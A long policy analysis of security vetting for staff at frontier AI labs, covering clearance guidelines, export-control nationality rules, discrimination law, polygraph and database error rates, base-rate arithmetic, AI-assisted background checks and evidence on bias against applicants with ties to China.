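Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose three grades of vetting. Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and stay under continuous vetting, in which automated checks run all the time instead of every few years.

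Khawam and Schnabel's scheme is easier to defend for ordinary staff than Thiergart and colleagues', which would have everyone, including people with only basic corporate access, complete a "Private SF-86". This is modelled on the US government's security clearance form, which covers relatives, foreign travel, debts, drug use and some mental health history. A lab gains little by collecting all this from its recruiters and caterers, and the files would be worth stealing. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, a theft that US officials attributed to China.

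A lab can also cut the number of people it has to vet intensively by giving fewer people dangerous access. In the SL5 design, a physical limit on bandwidth stops anyone from sending a model's weights out of their secure enclave, even if other protections fail. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. An engineer who cannot copy the weights without help is less useful to a foreign intelligence service, so the lab has less reason to turn that engineer away over a doubtful friendship.

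Such controls protect ideas less well. RAND has published a separate set of security levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind progress in AI. Unlike weights, these insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. A researcher who understands why a training method works can take that knowledge to a rival without copying a file. If labs graded posts by access to insights, the top grades might include most of the research staff, and grading would then spare few people intrusive vetting.

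Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that there are limits to what a company can find out about a person. They leave open whether the highest level of security requires government help, and how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard. An undated version of the same screening rule, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, describes two possible paths. The government could investigate and adjudicate in a formal partnership, or labs could run the five-level scheme without the government. Nevo would have two federal agencies design the screening process: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people who apply for or hold clearances. Nevo says this may require exemptions from employment law, and cites the nuclear regulator as a precedent.

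### The government's criteria for a clearance

For the most sensitive posts, Khawam and Schnabel suggest that labs adapt the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, known as SEAD 4. Federal agencies have used these since 8 June 2017 to decide who may hold a clearance or a sensitive government post. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints them. The 13 guidelines, lettered A to M, cover subjects from allegiance to the misuse of computers. Each lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can mitigate it. The adjudicator then considers the whole person, including how recent and how serious the conduct was, and resolves any remaining doubt against the applicant.

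Khawam and Schnabel were still recommending these guidelines in July 2026, but the follow-up after someone gets a clearance has changed. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) ended periodic reinvestigations for contractors' cleared staff. They now submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, and undergo continuous vetting in between.

Guideline B, on foreign influence, is likely to affect more AI researchers than any other guideline. Tully Legal's *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work* explains that it covers foreign contacts or interests that could create a conflict of interest or expose the person to pressure. Parents in Shanghai or a flat in Tehran could raise this concern. An applicant can mitigate it by showing that the relatives' work and location make pressure unlikely, that contact is casual and infrequent,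 or that the applicant has such deep ties to the United States that he or she would put American interests first.

Murphy (2017), a Defense Department administrative judge, decided the case of a woman with family connections to Afghanistan who had applied for a position of public trust. The department had sent her a statement of its concerns under Guideline B. She represented herself, and Murphy found that she had mitigated the concerns and granted her access to sensitive information. An official who read only a list of her relatives might have decided differently, because the applicant has to supply most mitigating facts of this kind.

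Guideline B also allows secret grounds. One of its listed concerns is counterintelligence information, which may be classified, indicating that giving the person access would be an unacceptable risk.

Guideline C covers foreign preference, meaning conduct that suggests a person would put another country ahead of the United States. Holding a second citizenship does not by itself raise a concern. According to ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017), clearance holders across the government may keep foreign passports and use them within limits. Hiding such a passport from security officials raises a concern, as does taking a job with a foreign government. A lab would have to rewrite this guideline for its foreign staff. A French citizen on a work visa may well prefer France to the United States, but that preference is weak evidence of whether they would steal model weights.

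Guideline F covers finances. Unpaid debts can suggest poor judgement or make a bribe more tempting, and unexplained wealth can suggest that the person has already taken one. The adjudicator can accept illness, divorce or job loss as the reason for a debt if the person then acted responsibly. The person can also show that they are repaying the debt, have good reason to dispute it, or got the money from a legal source. An engineer who has just sold several million dollars' worth of company shares would need only the paperwork from the sale. The second salary from a Chinese programme that worried Tom Lyons could come to light under this guideline and would be much harder to explain.

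### The substantive-contacts test

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of American military technology, contain a shorter test. Section 126.18 lets foreign companies that already have permission to receive unclassified defence technology share it with employees of other nationalities, on one of two conditions. Either the company's own government must have cleared those employees, or the company must screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China. An American lab could not rely on this section for its own staff, but Khawam and Schnabel recommend it as a model.

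Under section 126.18, nationality alone does not bar anyone. The vetter looks for regular travel to a restricted country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business relationships, a home or a salary there, and any other conduct that suggests the person might pass technology on. A vetter can therefore distinguish a Chinese citizen who left as a child and has no ties to the country from one who spends each summer at a military university there.

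It works less well for the many people between those extremes. A researcher who rings her mother in Wuhan every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national. The regulation presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in the listed countries is a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise. Most people who grew up in China have family there, so a lab that simply counted contacts would come close to testing for nationality. The lab could avoid this by adding the mitigating conditions from Guideline B and considering what a relative does for a living and whether anyone could use that relative to put pressure on the researcher.

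### The letter to Anthropic

American export law often makes nationality decisive. Under the Commerce Department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum.

The department's letter of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5, extended this approach to two entire models and to every foreign nationality. A Canadian engineer with ten blameless years in the industry lost access and had nothing to rebut, because there was no finding about anyone's conduct. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a US citizen with undeclared payments from Beijing would have kept access.

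The department lifted the controls after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models. It could take similar action against any lab's next model. Khawam and Schnabel also cite a report in The Information that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI.

A reasonable argument for using nationality is that if a government can compel someone, that person's good conduct so far is weak evidence of what they would do under a threat to their family. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025) records testimony from Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, that Chinese law requires citizens to hand over information when the state tells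 them to. Dabbar suggested that the Senate consider extending a ban on nationals of adversary countries, which applies at the department's three nuclear security laboratories, to all 17 of its national laboratories.

But that threat depends as much on where a person's family lives as on their citizenship. An American citizen whose parents live in Beijing may be more exposed than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California. A ban by nationality also misses people who act for money or prestige, such as Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted of lying to Pentagon investigators about a Chinese talent programme. At the same hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich pointed out that Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who helped build the atomic bomb, were immigrants from enemy countries.

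Officials can consider a person's conduct to some extent when they review an individual export licence application. Each application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the employee will pass technology on. The employee must stay away from the controlled work during the review. The Commerce Department's rules contain exceptions for nationals of partner countries but no comparable one for Chinese nationals, and the policy under ITAR is to deny them licences. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect labs to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons-related tests but let them use the models for other work.

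### What discrimination law forbids

A lab that chooses on its own to be cautious about certain nationalities has much less legal protection than one that follows an export order. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with 15 or more staff to treat people worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. National origin means the country a person or their ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973) the Supreme Court held that national origin does not include citizenship, although an employer still breaks the law if it uses a citizenship rule to disguise discrimination based on national origin.

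A neutral rule can also violate Title VII. If a question about foreign relatives excludes far more people of one national origin than another, the lab may have to show that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them.

Title VII's national security exception lets an employer refuse someone who has not met a security requirement for the post, provided the requirement belongs to a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. A clearance rule of the kind the NSA is considering could qualify, and courts have been reluctant to examine the merits of clearance decisions. A lab's own policy would not qualify. An agency's recommendation under a voluntary partnership probably wouldn't either, because the lab is free to ignore it. So a lab that refused a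 researcher on an agency's advice might have to defend the refusal in court without having seen the agency's reasons.

Under 8 U.S.C. 1324b, employers with at least four staff may not dismiss or refuse to hire people because of their citizenship status if they are US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or recent permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship soon after they become eligible. The law does not protect researchers on temporary work visas. The ban also does not apply where another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires the employer to discriminate by citizenship status.

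Export rules treat permanent residents and refugees the same way as citizens, so they do not require a lab to turn them away. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that the company had demanded extra documents from permanent residents in its export-control checks. A lab is safer asking everyone in the same grade the same questions about payments, contacts and travel than asking only people with Chinese names.

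### How accurate is the polygraph?

Even fair criteria don't help much if the vetter gets the facts wrong. American intelligence agencies use the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from testing applicants this way, but it lets the federal government test the staff of companies that work for intelligence agencies. If labs move from their own vetting to government clearances, some researchers could face a test that their lab could not legally give them.

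In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council found that when examiners asked about a specific incident, and the subjects had no training in beating the test, the polygraph separated lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because there is no known incident, so the examiner has to ask general questions about years of someone's life. An honest person may be unsure whether a lunch with a foreign colleague counts as an unreported contact.

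The review considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies. It assumed generous accuracy and compared a strict pass mark with a lenient one.

| Pass mark | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | About 40 | About 9,950 |

With the strict pass mark, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the lenient pass mark, nearly all the innocent people pass, but so do eight of the ten spies. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research published since the committee's report and found that its quality had changed little and that the committee's conclusions were still correct.

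Agencies still use the polygraph partly because they have nothing they like better. An interviewee in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) accepted that it measures physiology and not truth, but called it the only tool the United States really has for catching spies. A better defence is that people confess during the test. Some of those confessions matter, but a commentary in Defense One (2025) describes strong applicants who volunteered old drug use or minor security breaches after an examiner mentioned an anomaly. These admissions would not have disqualified the applicants, but they changed how officials saw them. The same commentary reports that agencies have halted clearances after strong reactions to questions about foreign contacts or drugs, even when nobody documented disqualifying conduct.

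### Wrong names and incomplete records

Audits have found plenty of errors in government databases, even though these seem more reliable than a polygraph chart. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined possible matches with the terrorist watch list. Agencies had referred tens of thousands of these to the centre that runs the list, and about half involved someone else with a similar name. The following year the Justice Department's inspector general tested 105 watch-list records that had already been through quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38 per cent.

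A record can also mislead even when it is about the right person. The Attorney General reported in 2006 that about half the arrest records in the FBI's main criminal history system did not show how the case ended. An employer who sees an arrest without the acquittal that followed may draw the wrong conclusion. Officials can also make mistakes on forms. A federal judge found in 2014 that Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was put on the no-fly list in 2004 because an official had filled in a form incorrectly.

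An incomplete file can help a spy as well as harm an innocent person. In 2009 the GAO estimated that 87 per cent of about 3,500 investigation reports used for new Top Secret clearances at the Defense Department lacked some required documents. All these figures are 17 to 20 years old, and agencies have since rebuilt many of their systems, so the figures don't show the current error rate.

### How many of the people flagged would be spies?

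Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom are spies. Its check catches 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 250 innocent people. The share of adverse findings that are correct is therefore

0.001 × 0.8 / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.016.

Only about 1.6 per cent of the people flagged are spies. If the lab dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 62 honest employees for every spy it removed.

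Now suppose the lab has a second check, as accurate as the first, and the two checks' errors are unrelated. The result depends on whether the lab acts only when both checks flag someone or when either does.

| Rule | Spies flagged, on average | Innocent staff flagged | Share of those flagged who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4 of 5 | About 250 | 1.6% |
| Both checks must flag the person | 3.2 of 5 | About 12 | 20% |
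| Either check is enough | 4.8 of 5 | About 487 | 1% |

Requiring both checks to agree spares about 95 per cent of the innocent people but misses almost one more spy. That may still be too great a risk for a lab guarding its most valuable model. But the lab can keep a flagged person away from the weights while it runs the second check, and avoid dismissing anyone because of a single result.

The improvement depends on the two checks making unrelated errors. If a lab's investigator and a federal agency both search a database that mixes up the records of two people called Wei Zhang, they will make the same mistake, so their agreement proves nothing. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false positives, about 125 innocent people would remain under suspicion with the same 3.2 spies, and only 2.5 per cent of those flagged would be spies. A lab that receives a recommendation without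 the evidence can't tell whether the agency has confirmed the lab's suspicion or only read the same source.

The employee's own account is a promising second check because it can include evidence that no database contains, such as a payslip, an invitation or a different date of birth. The vetter has to verify it, since spies will lie.

Grading posts also raises the share of flagged people who are spies. If the lab checks only the 100 people who can move model weights, it will wrongly flag about five. If two of the five spies are among those 100, about a quarter of the people flagged will be spies. The other three spies go unchecked, which is tolerable only if the lab's technical controls keep them away from the weights.

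Repeated screening has the opposite effect. If errors were independent between rounds, an honest employee would have about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false flag in five rounds. Under the SL5 draft, someone at the highest level would go through five rounds in about five and a half years.

### AI in background checks

DCSA has turned to AI because it has so many people to check. In a written statement to a House committee, Overbaugh (2026) counted 142,800 Top Secret investigations, 426,400 Secret investigations and about 1.6 million quick criminal history checks. The agency's vetting services support more than four million federal personnel, so an error affecting one person in a thousand would reach about 4,000 people.

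In June 2026, a DCSA official said that AI makes "little tiny decisions" and that the agency then brings the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). DCSA also promised in its strategic plan that "people will own every trust decision". It intends to give adjudicators decision-support software and direct cases to them according to risk.

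Small decisions by the AI, such as whether two records belong to the same person or whether a payment came from a foreign government, can matter more than they seem to. If the AI gets one wrong and the adjudicator sees only a summary, the adjudicator may reason carefully from a false premise. Human review adds a second check only if the adjudicator can open the original record and has time to read it.

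The Pentagon has been less clear about AI and lie detection. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that in July 2026 it was preparing tools that analyse text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. Asked about these plans, DCSA said its current research on modernising the polygraph did not use generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other models, described in its researchers' slides, that look for "deceptive speech" patterns in spoken and written language. Critics told Sternstein that such tools lack scientific support and would compound the errors of the existing test.

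Academics with military funding are more comparable to AI lab researchers, since most of them do unclassified work. In May 2025, an inspector general found that the Pentagon had assigned too few people to look for foreign ties in more than 27,000 research awards. According to C4ISRNET, two people were overseeing the awards. The Pentagon responded in January 2026 by directing its AI office to identify tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring.

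Under the Pentagon's rules, officials cannot deny an American researcher funding solely for writing a paper with a scientist in China. They have to consider the researcher's own disclosures about money and affiliations. Software can easily miss these distinctions. A House committee used AI tools to help prepare a report on Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. The report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a Chinese author's paper as Pentagon-funded because it cited work funded by the US military.

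Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that human investigators had made the same mistakes in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped most of the cases. Software that learns from co-authorship and affiliation records can repeat those mistakes much faster. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, is more optimistic. He argues that automation can pick out important signals from many duplicate alerts, but agrees that human analysts should judge context and intent.

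The Pentagon says that its tools assist human experts, but it will not disclose its criteria or how it weighs them. A researcher therefore can't find out whether a co-authored paper from 2019 counts against them. Even government contractors have trouble seeing how the checks work. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, September 2026) reported that contractors had complained about continuous vetting and were asking DCSA for data on how it handles and resolves alerts. The most useful figure would be the share of alerts that turn out to concern the wrong person or to have an innocent explanation.

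## Checking for bias by national origin and race

False alerts do more harm when they fall mostly on one group. Checking whether they do requires figures for each group. US agencies hold many of these figures, but in separate places.

### Who has the figures

The clearance process does not record an applicant's race. Hiring offices do, so anyone looking for racial gaps must first join the two sets of records, as *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* explains (Piquado, Beaghley and colleagues, 2022). *A Diverse and Trusted Workforce* (Beaghley, Paige and colleagues, 2023) notes that investigators can often infer race or ethnicity from the application form or from meeting the applicant. An investigator can therefore act on a bias that an auditor cannot detect from the clearance records alone. The 2023 report suggests asking applicants to volunteer the information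 and keeping it from the officials who decide their cases.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances across the government, told Congress in May 2022 that it was examining whether race or ethnicity affected the length and result of clearance investigations. Federal News Network's *Is the security clearance process biased?* quotes its report, which suggested that some groups might fare worse because they have more contacts in countries such as China. The then director, Avril Haines, also said that minorities' share of the intelligence agencies' new hires in 2020 was more than 10 per cent lower than their share of applicants. That gap could arise at any stage of recruitment, so it is weak evidence about vetting.

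Joined records may still be unreliable. In December 2025 GAO reported that more than 60 per cent of the clearance data it reviewed from the 2024 financial year was inaccurate or incomplete.

### Studies of race and clearance outcomes

GAO's *Managing DOE* (1994) examined the Energy Department's suspension of 425 clearances held by contractors' staff in New Mexico, South Carolina and Tennessee between 1989 and 1993. It used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large if people were suspended at random. At Savannah River in 1992, African Americans made up about 20 per cent of the people with clearances and accounted for 27 of the 56 suspensions. At the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories in 1993, Hispanic employees made up about 23 per cent of staff and accounted for 14 of the 30 suspensions.

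Gaps appeared at all three locations in some years and not in others. Some were based on very few people. At Oak Ridge, one Hispanic employee among the 17 people suspended counted as a significant disparity because Hispanics were only 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Energy Department officials objected that GAO had ignored age and type of job. GAO replied that it had not tried to explain the gaps and that the department should do so. The study provides little evidence about staff with ties to China, since no Asian employee lost a clearance in New Mexico or at Oak Ridge in those five years.

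The department looked into the gaps and said it could not prove that discrimination had caused them. It then set up a process to record the race of everyone whose clearance it suspended, but GAO noted that the department had no further plans to check those records for disparities.

A much larger study, *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in DON's Personnel Security* (2023), found almost no gaps. Lo, Ciani and colleagues, who work for or with PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security, matched personnel and clearance records for 976,858 people who worked for the US Navy and Marine Corps between 2017 and 2019, including civilians and contractors. Among people with a case under adjudication, 1.4 per cent of white staff received a statement of reasons, the formal notice that the government intends to refuse or withdraw a clearance. The figure was 1.3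 per cent for both Black staff and Asian or Pacific Islander staff. Among service members, officials refused or revoked clearances for 0.56 per cent of those who were not US citizens at birth and 0.52 per cent of those who were.

The figures in Lo and colleagues' tables are strangely uniform. The share of people with a case under adjudication was between 42 and 44 per cent in every racial group, for both sexes and for every region of birth. Lo and colleagues suggest that standard procedures and legal checks prevent bias, or that the Navy's recruitment rules have already turned away people with difficult files. But the share was also 43 per cent both for service members and for civilians and contractors, even though these groups join at different ages and need clearances for different reasons. Age and type of job predicted almost nothing either.

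One possible explanation is that the matching attached many people's clearance results to the wrong personnel records, which would hide any real gap. The tables can't show whether this happened, but PERSEREC could check by tracing a sample of people by hand. Until it does, the study is weaker evidence of fairness than its size suggests.

It also could not test the question that matters most to AI labs, because it grouped countries by region and by terrorism risk, so sailors from Manila and Shanghai both counted as born in Asia. It did not cover appeals or how long each group waited for a decision.

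PERSEREC (2024) studied 437,162 people across the whole Defense Department who went through adjudication in the 2022 financial year, and 42,962 whose cases involved a security incident. Race and sex had statistically significant but weak relationships with how long adjudication took, who received a statement of reasons and who did not get a favourable result. In samples this large, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. PERSEREC's public summary does not report how large the gaps were or which groups did worse, and it says the causes need more research.

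### Decisions by country

Security clearance decisions contain more evidence about national origin than about race, because judges name the foreign country when they explain a decision. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which hears disputed cases involving contractors' staff, publishes its decisions without names. Miller (2018) collected 20,514 of them from 1996 to 2016 for *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions*, a draft report for Carnegie Mellon University. For applicants with ties to a single foreign country, she counted the results by country.

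| Country of ties | Decisions | Clearance granted |
|---|---|---|
| India | 140 | 76.4% |
| Taiwan | 231 | 69.3% |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 60.8% |
| Israel | 161 | 53.4% |
| China | 271 | 36.9% |
| Iran | 278 | 35.6% |
| Russia | 107 | 33.6% |

Most people with family in China or Taiwan have Chinese ancestry, yet applicants with ties to Taiwan won nearly twice as often as those with ties to China. If judges were reacting only to ancestry, the two rates should be close. The judges seem to be reacting largely to the foreign government, as the guideline on foreign influence requires.

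That does not show that the gap is the right size. Miller did not adjust for the facts of each case, such as whether a relative was a retired teacher or an army officer. Her figures also leave out applicants whom the government cleared without a dispute and those who gave up before a decision. If officials challenged one in five applicants with family in China and one in 50 with family in Britain, the published decisions would not show it. DCSA, which now adjudicates these cases, would have to supply the missing numbers.

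Sheldon Cohen, a lawyer who specialises in clearances, read the individual decisions more closely. He found 47 cases about Israel up to February 2006, according to FAS's *Foreign Influence, Israel and the Security Clearance Process*. Applicants had won 18 and lost 29, and he could not predict the results from the facts. It seemed to him that the government treated ties to Israel more like ties to China than ties to Britain or France. Another lawyer, who represented an engineer with a mother and sister in Israel, asked for the list of countries where having relatives created a vulnerability. An official told him that no such list existed, J. Weekly reported. Without a written list, an applicant can't argue that an official misapplied it.

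### The Commerce Department's security unit

Statistics on refusals cover only people whom someone has already chosen to investigate. At the Commerce Department, the Investigations and Threat Management Service chose whom to investigate in a way that would have distorted any later count.

The unit's job was to protect the department's people, buildings and information. In July 2021, Senator Roger Wicker's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published an investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen whistleblowers. The staff reported that agents had searched employees' email for particular phrases in Chinese, then run their "ethnic surnames" through secure databases without evidence of wrongdoing. The unit concentrated on parts of the department with many Asian American staff. Agents searched offices secretly at night and left cases open for years.

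The committee's staff concluded that the unit had no legal authority for much of this work, and that it opened cases partly to exaggerate its success at finding security risks. Their sources included former employees who had clashed with the unit's managers, so some accounts may be one-sided. But after a review by its own lawyers, the department announced in September 2021 that it would close the unit.

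The search method would produce a biased record even if every agent judged the results fairly. Suppose one employee in 20 in every office has broken a rule about reporting outside work. If agents read only the email of people who write in Chinese, everyone they catch will write in Chinese. The case files would then seem to justify searching the same group's email again.

#### Sherry Chen

Sherry Chen, a hydrologist and naturalised US citizen, forecast floods in Ohio for the National Weather Service, part of the Commerce Department. On a visit to China in 2012 she met a former classmate who had become a vice-minister for water. He asked how the United States paid for repairs to its reservoirs. Back at work, Chen looked for an answer, sent him links to public web pages and asked a colleague at another agency for help. She also looked at a government database of dams, using a password a co-worker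 had shared.

The colleague reported Chen. In June 2013, two agents from the Commerce unit questioned her for about seven hours. She told them she had last seen the official in 2011, but it was actually 2012. The FBI arrested her in October 2014, and prosecutors accused her of taking restricted data and lying to the agents. In March 2015, a week before the trial, prosecutors dropped all the charges.

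The Commerce Department dismissed Chen anyway in 2016, on much the same grounds. In April 2018 a judge at the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, called her a victim of gross injustice and ordered the department to give her back her job. The department appealed, but the board had too few members to rule, so the case stalled while she stayed on paid leave. In November 2022 the government settled for $550,000 from the department and another $1.25 million paid over ten years.

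Chen had broken at least one ordinary rule by using a password that wasn't hers, which a supervisor could have dealt with quickly. Her meeting with a Chinese official made it look like espionage, but she had an innocent explanation that investigators could have checked against the emails she sent. The settlement does not establish that the agents suspected her because of her ancestry. Testing that would require the unit's files on other employees who shared passwords, including those with no connection to China.

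### Restrictions on American diplomats

Some unequal treatment never appears in refusal figures. For years the State Department could give a diplomat a full clearance but attach an assignment restriction, which barred that person from working in a particular country or on its affairs. Security officials usually cited foreign relatives or other foreign ties. Asian American diplomats complained that these restrictions kept them from posts where their languages and knowledge would have been most useful.

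Andy Kim, who later became a US senator, worked at the department and held a Top Secret clearance. He has described receiving a letter that barred him from working on Korea, although he had not applied to do so. He would still count as a success in clearance statistics, because he held a clearance.

A restriction can be a sensible compromise. The Chinese authorities can more easily put pressure on a diplomat whose parents live in Beijing if the diplomat is posted there rather than in Brussels, and a ban on one posting does less damage than losing a clearance. But the diplomats had difficulty finding out what the concern was and getting anyone to reconsider it. In 2016 Congress told the department to create an appeal process. In March 2023 the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that the department would stop attaching new restrictions to clearances and had already lifted more than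 half of the existing ones. Security officials can still review postings to countries with the most serious spying threats, and these reviews may affect some careers in the same way.

Judging by the number lifted, many restrictions were probably unnecessary or no longer needed. To find out whether they fell unfairly on Asian Americans, an auditor would need to use the department's files to compare diplomats of different ancestry with similar ties to the same country. An AI lab should likewise record partial refusals, such as hiring a researcher but keeping them off one project.

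### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and other threats from the Chinese government. C4ISRNET counts 77 cases. In about 30 per cent of them, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, though the rules often did not require disclosure, or the partners and funding did not exist.

Some of the initiative's cases involved real espionage. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aviation secrets, and he received a 20-year sentence. Prosecutors had a much worse record in the academic cases, even counting the conviction of Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist.

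- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial for hiding ties to a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.
- Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced charges of concealing Chinese connections in a grant application. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 after Energy Department officials said the form had not required him to disclose them.
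- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, lost before a jury in April 2022. The trial judge threw out three of the four convictions, and an appeals court reversed the last one in 2024.

MIT Technology Review found that nearly nine in ten of the people charged under the China Initiative were of Chinese heritage. That figure is weak evidence of bias, because a programme aimed at the Chinese government would probably charge many people with ties to China even if nobody involved was biased. Error rates are more useful. Andrew Kim, a law professor, studied a sample of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2015, before the initiative began. He estimated that as many as one in five Asian defendants may have been innocent, about twice the rate for other defendants. His estimate is uncertain because he had to guess defendants' ancestry from their names, and because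 prosecutors sometimes drop cases against guilty people.

Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's national security division, ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. He said his review had found no sign that prosecutors had acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for cases involving China or treated people with family ties to the country differently. Scientists and universities had also told him that the prosecutions were discouraging research. He replaced the initiative with a strategy covering several hostile states and said his division would supervise academic cases more closely, looking for proof of intent and a real connection to national security.

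The department was reviewing its own decisions, which is a reason for caution about the result. Even if Olsen is right about the prosecutors, the initiative may have treated scientists unequally. Prosecutors can apply the same standard to every file while investigators bring them files almost entirely about scientists who work with China.

### Could unequal refusal rates be fair?

Security officials can reasonably reply that if a foreign state recruits through family and national ties, people with those ties run a higher risk of being approached or threatened, and a fair rule will refuse more of them. Congress accepted part of this argument in the U.S. Code's *Report on best practices to protect privacy, civil liberties, and civil rights*, which says that China appears to be "specifically targeting the Chinese-American community for intelligence purposes". The same section warns that this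 could lead people to question Chinese Americans' loyalty and to profile them by race. In a clearance case that the Department of Defense (2011) published, the government pointed out that China ranked second to Iran as a destination for illegal exports of restricted US technology in recent federal prosecutions.

How far China favours recruits of Chinese descent is open to dispute. In June 2022, an author at the Cato Institute asked ODNI for an intelligence assessment that reportedly found China does not give them priority, and waited more than two years for a response. Being approached also does not mean being recruited. If a foreign service contacts many people in one group and nearly all refuse, membership of that group is weak evidence that someone will betray an employer.

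Even a real difference in risk would explain only a small gap in refusals. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a spy in one group and three in 1,000 are spies in another. If the same check caught 80 per cent of spies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest people in both groups, it would flag 5.1 per cent of the first group and 5.2 per cent of the second. Tripling the number of spies barely changes the total, because almost everyone the check flags is honest.

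A large gap must therefore come mainly from how the check treats honest people. The check may flag more honest people in one group because more of them have parents abroad. That could be lawful and even sensible if having parents abroad is a useful warning sign, but it puts honest members of the group at a disadvantage. The gap could also come from bias, if the vetter treats the same facts as more suspicious when the person has a Chinese name.

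To separate these explanations, an auditor could give adjudicators pairs of test files that differ only in the applicant's ancestry. In one, a white American has married into a family in Shanghai. In the other, a Chinese American has relatives there with the same jobs and sees them equally often. If adjudicators refuse the second applicant more often, foreign ties can't explain the difference. The country should be the same in both files, because officials may have good grounds for treating ties to China and Canada differently.

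Test files show how adjudicators behave when they might suspect a test. The usual way to check for bias in real cases is to compare how often refusals turn out to be mistakes across groups.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, a lab has vetted 2,000 staff in two groups that differ in national origin. Independent reviewers then use all the evidence and each person's answer to re-examine every refusal, so the results do not depend on who had the confidence or money to appeal.

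| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetted | 1,600 | 400 |
| Refused | 48 (3%) | 40 (10%) |
| Refusals reversed | 12 (25%) | 20 (50%) |
| Mistaken refusals as a share of all staff | 0.75% | 5% |
| Refusals upheld as a share of all staff | 2.25% | 5% |

The lab refused people in group B more than three times as often, and reviewers reversed those refusals twice as often. To see how much of this could be chance, the auditor calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for each gap, roughly the range of true values that fit the data:

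gap ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people used to calculate them. For refusals, the gap is 7 percentage points, with an interval from about 3.9 to 10.1. For reversals, it is 25 points, with an interval from about 5 to 45. Both gaps are probably real, but the estimate for reversals is based on only 88 refusals, so the true gap could be small or very large. In a lab half the size with the same rates, the interval for reversals would run from about −3 to 53 points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

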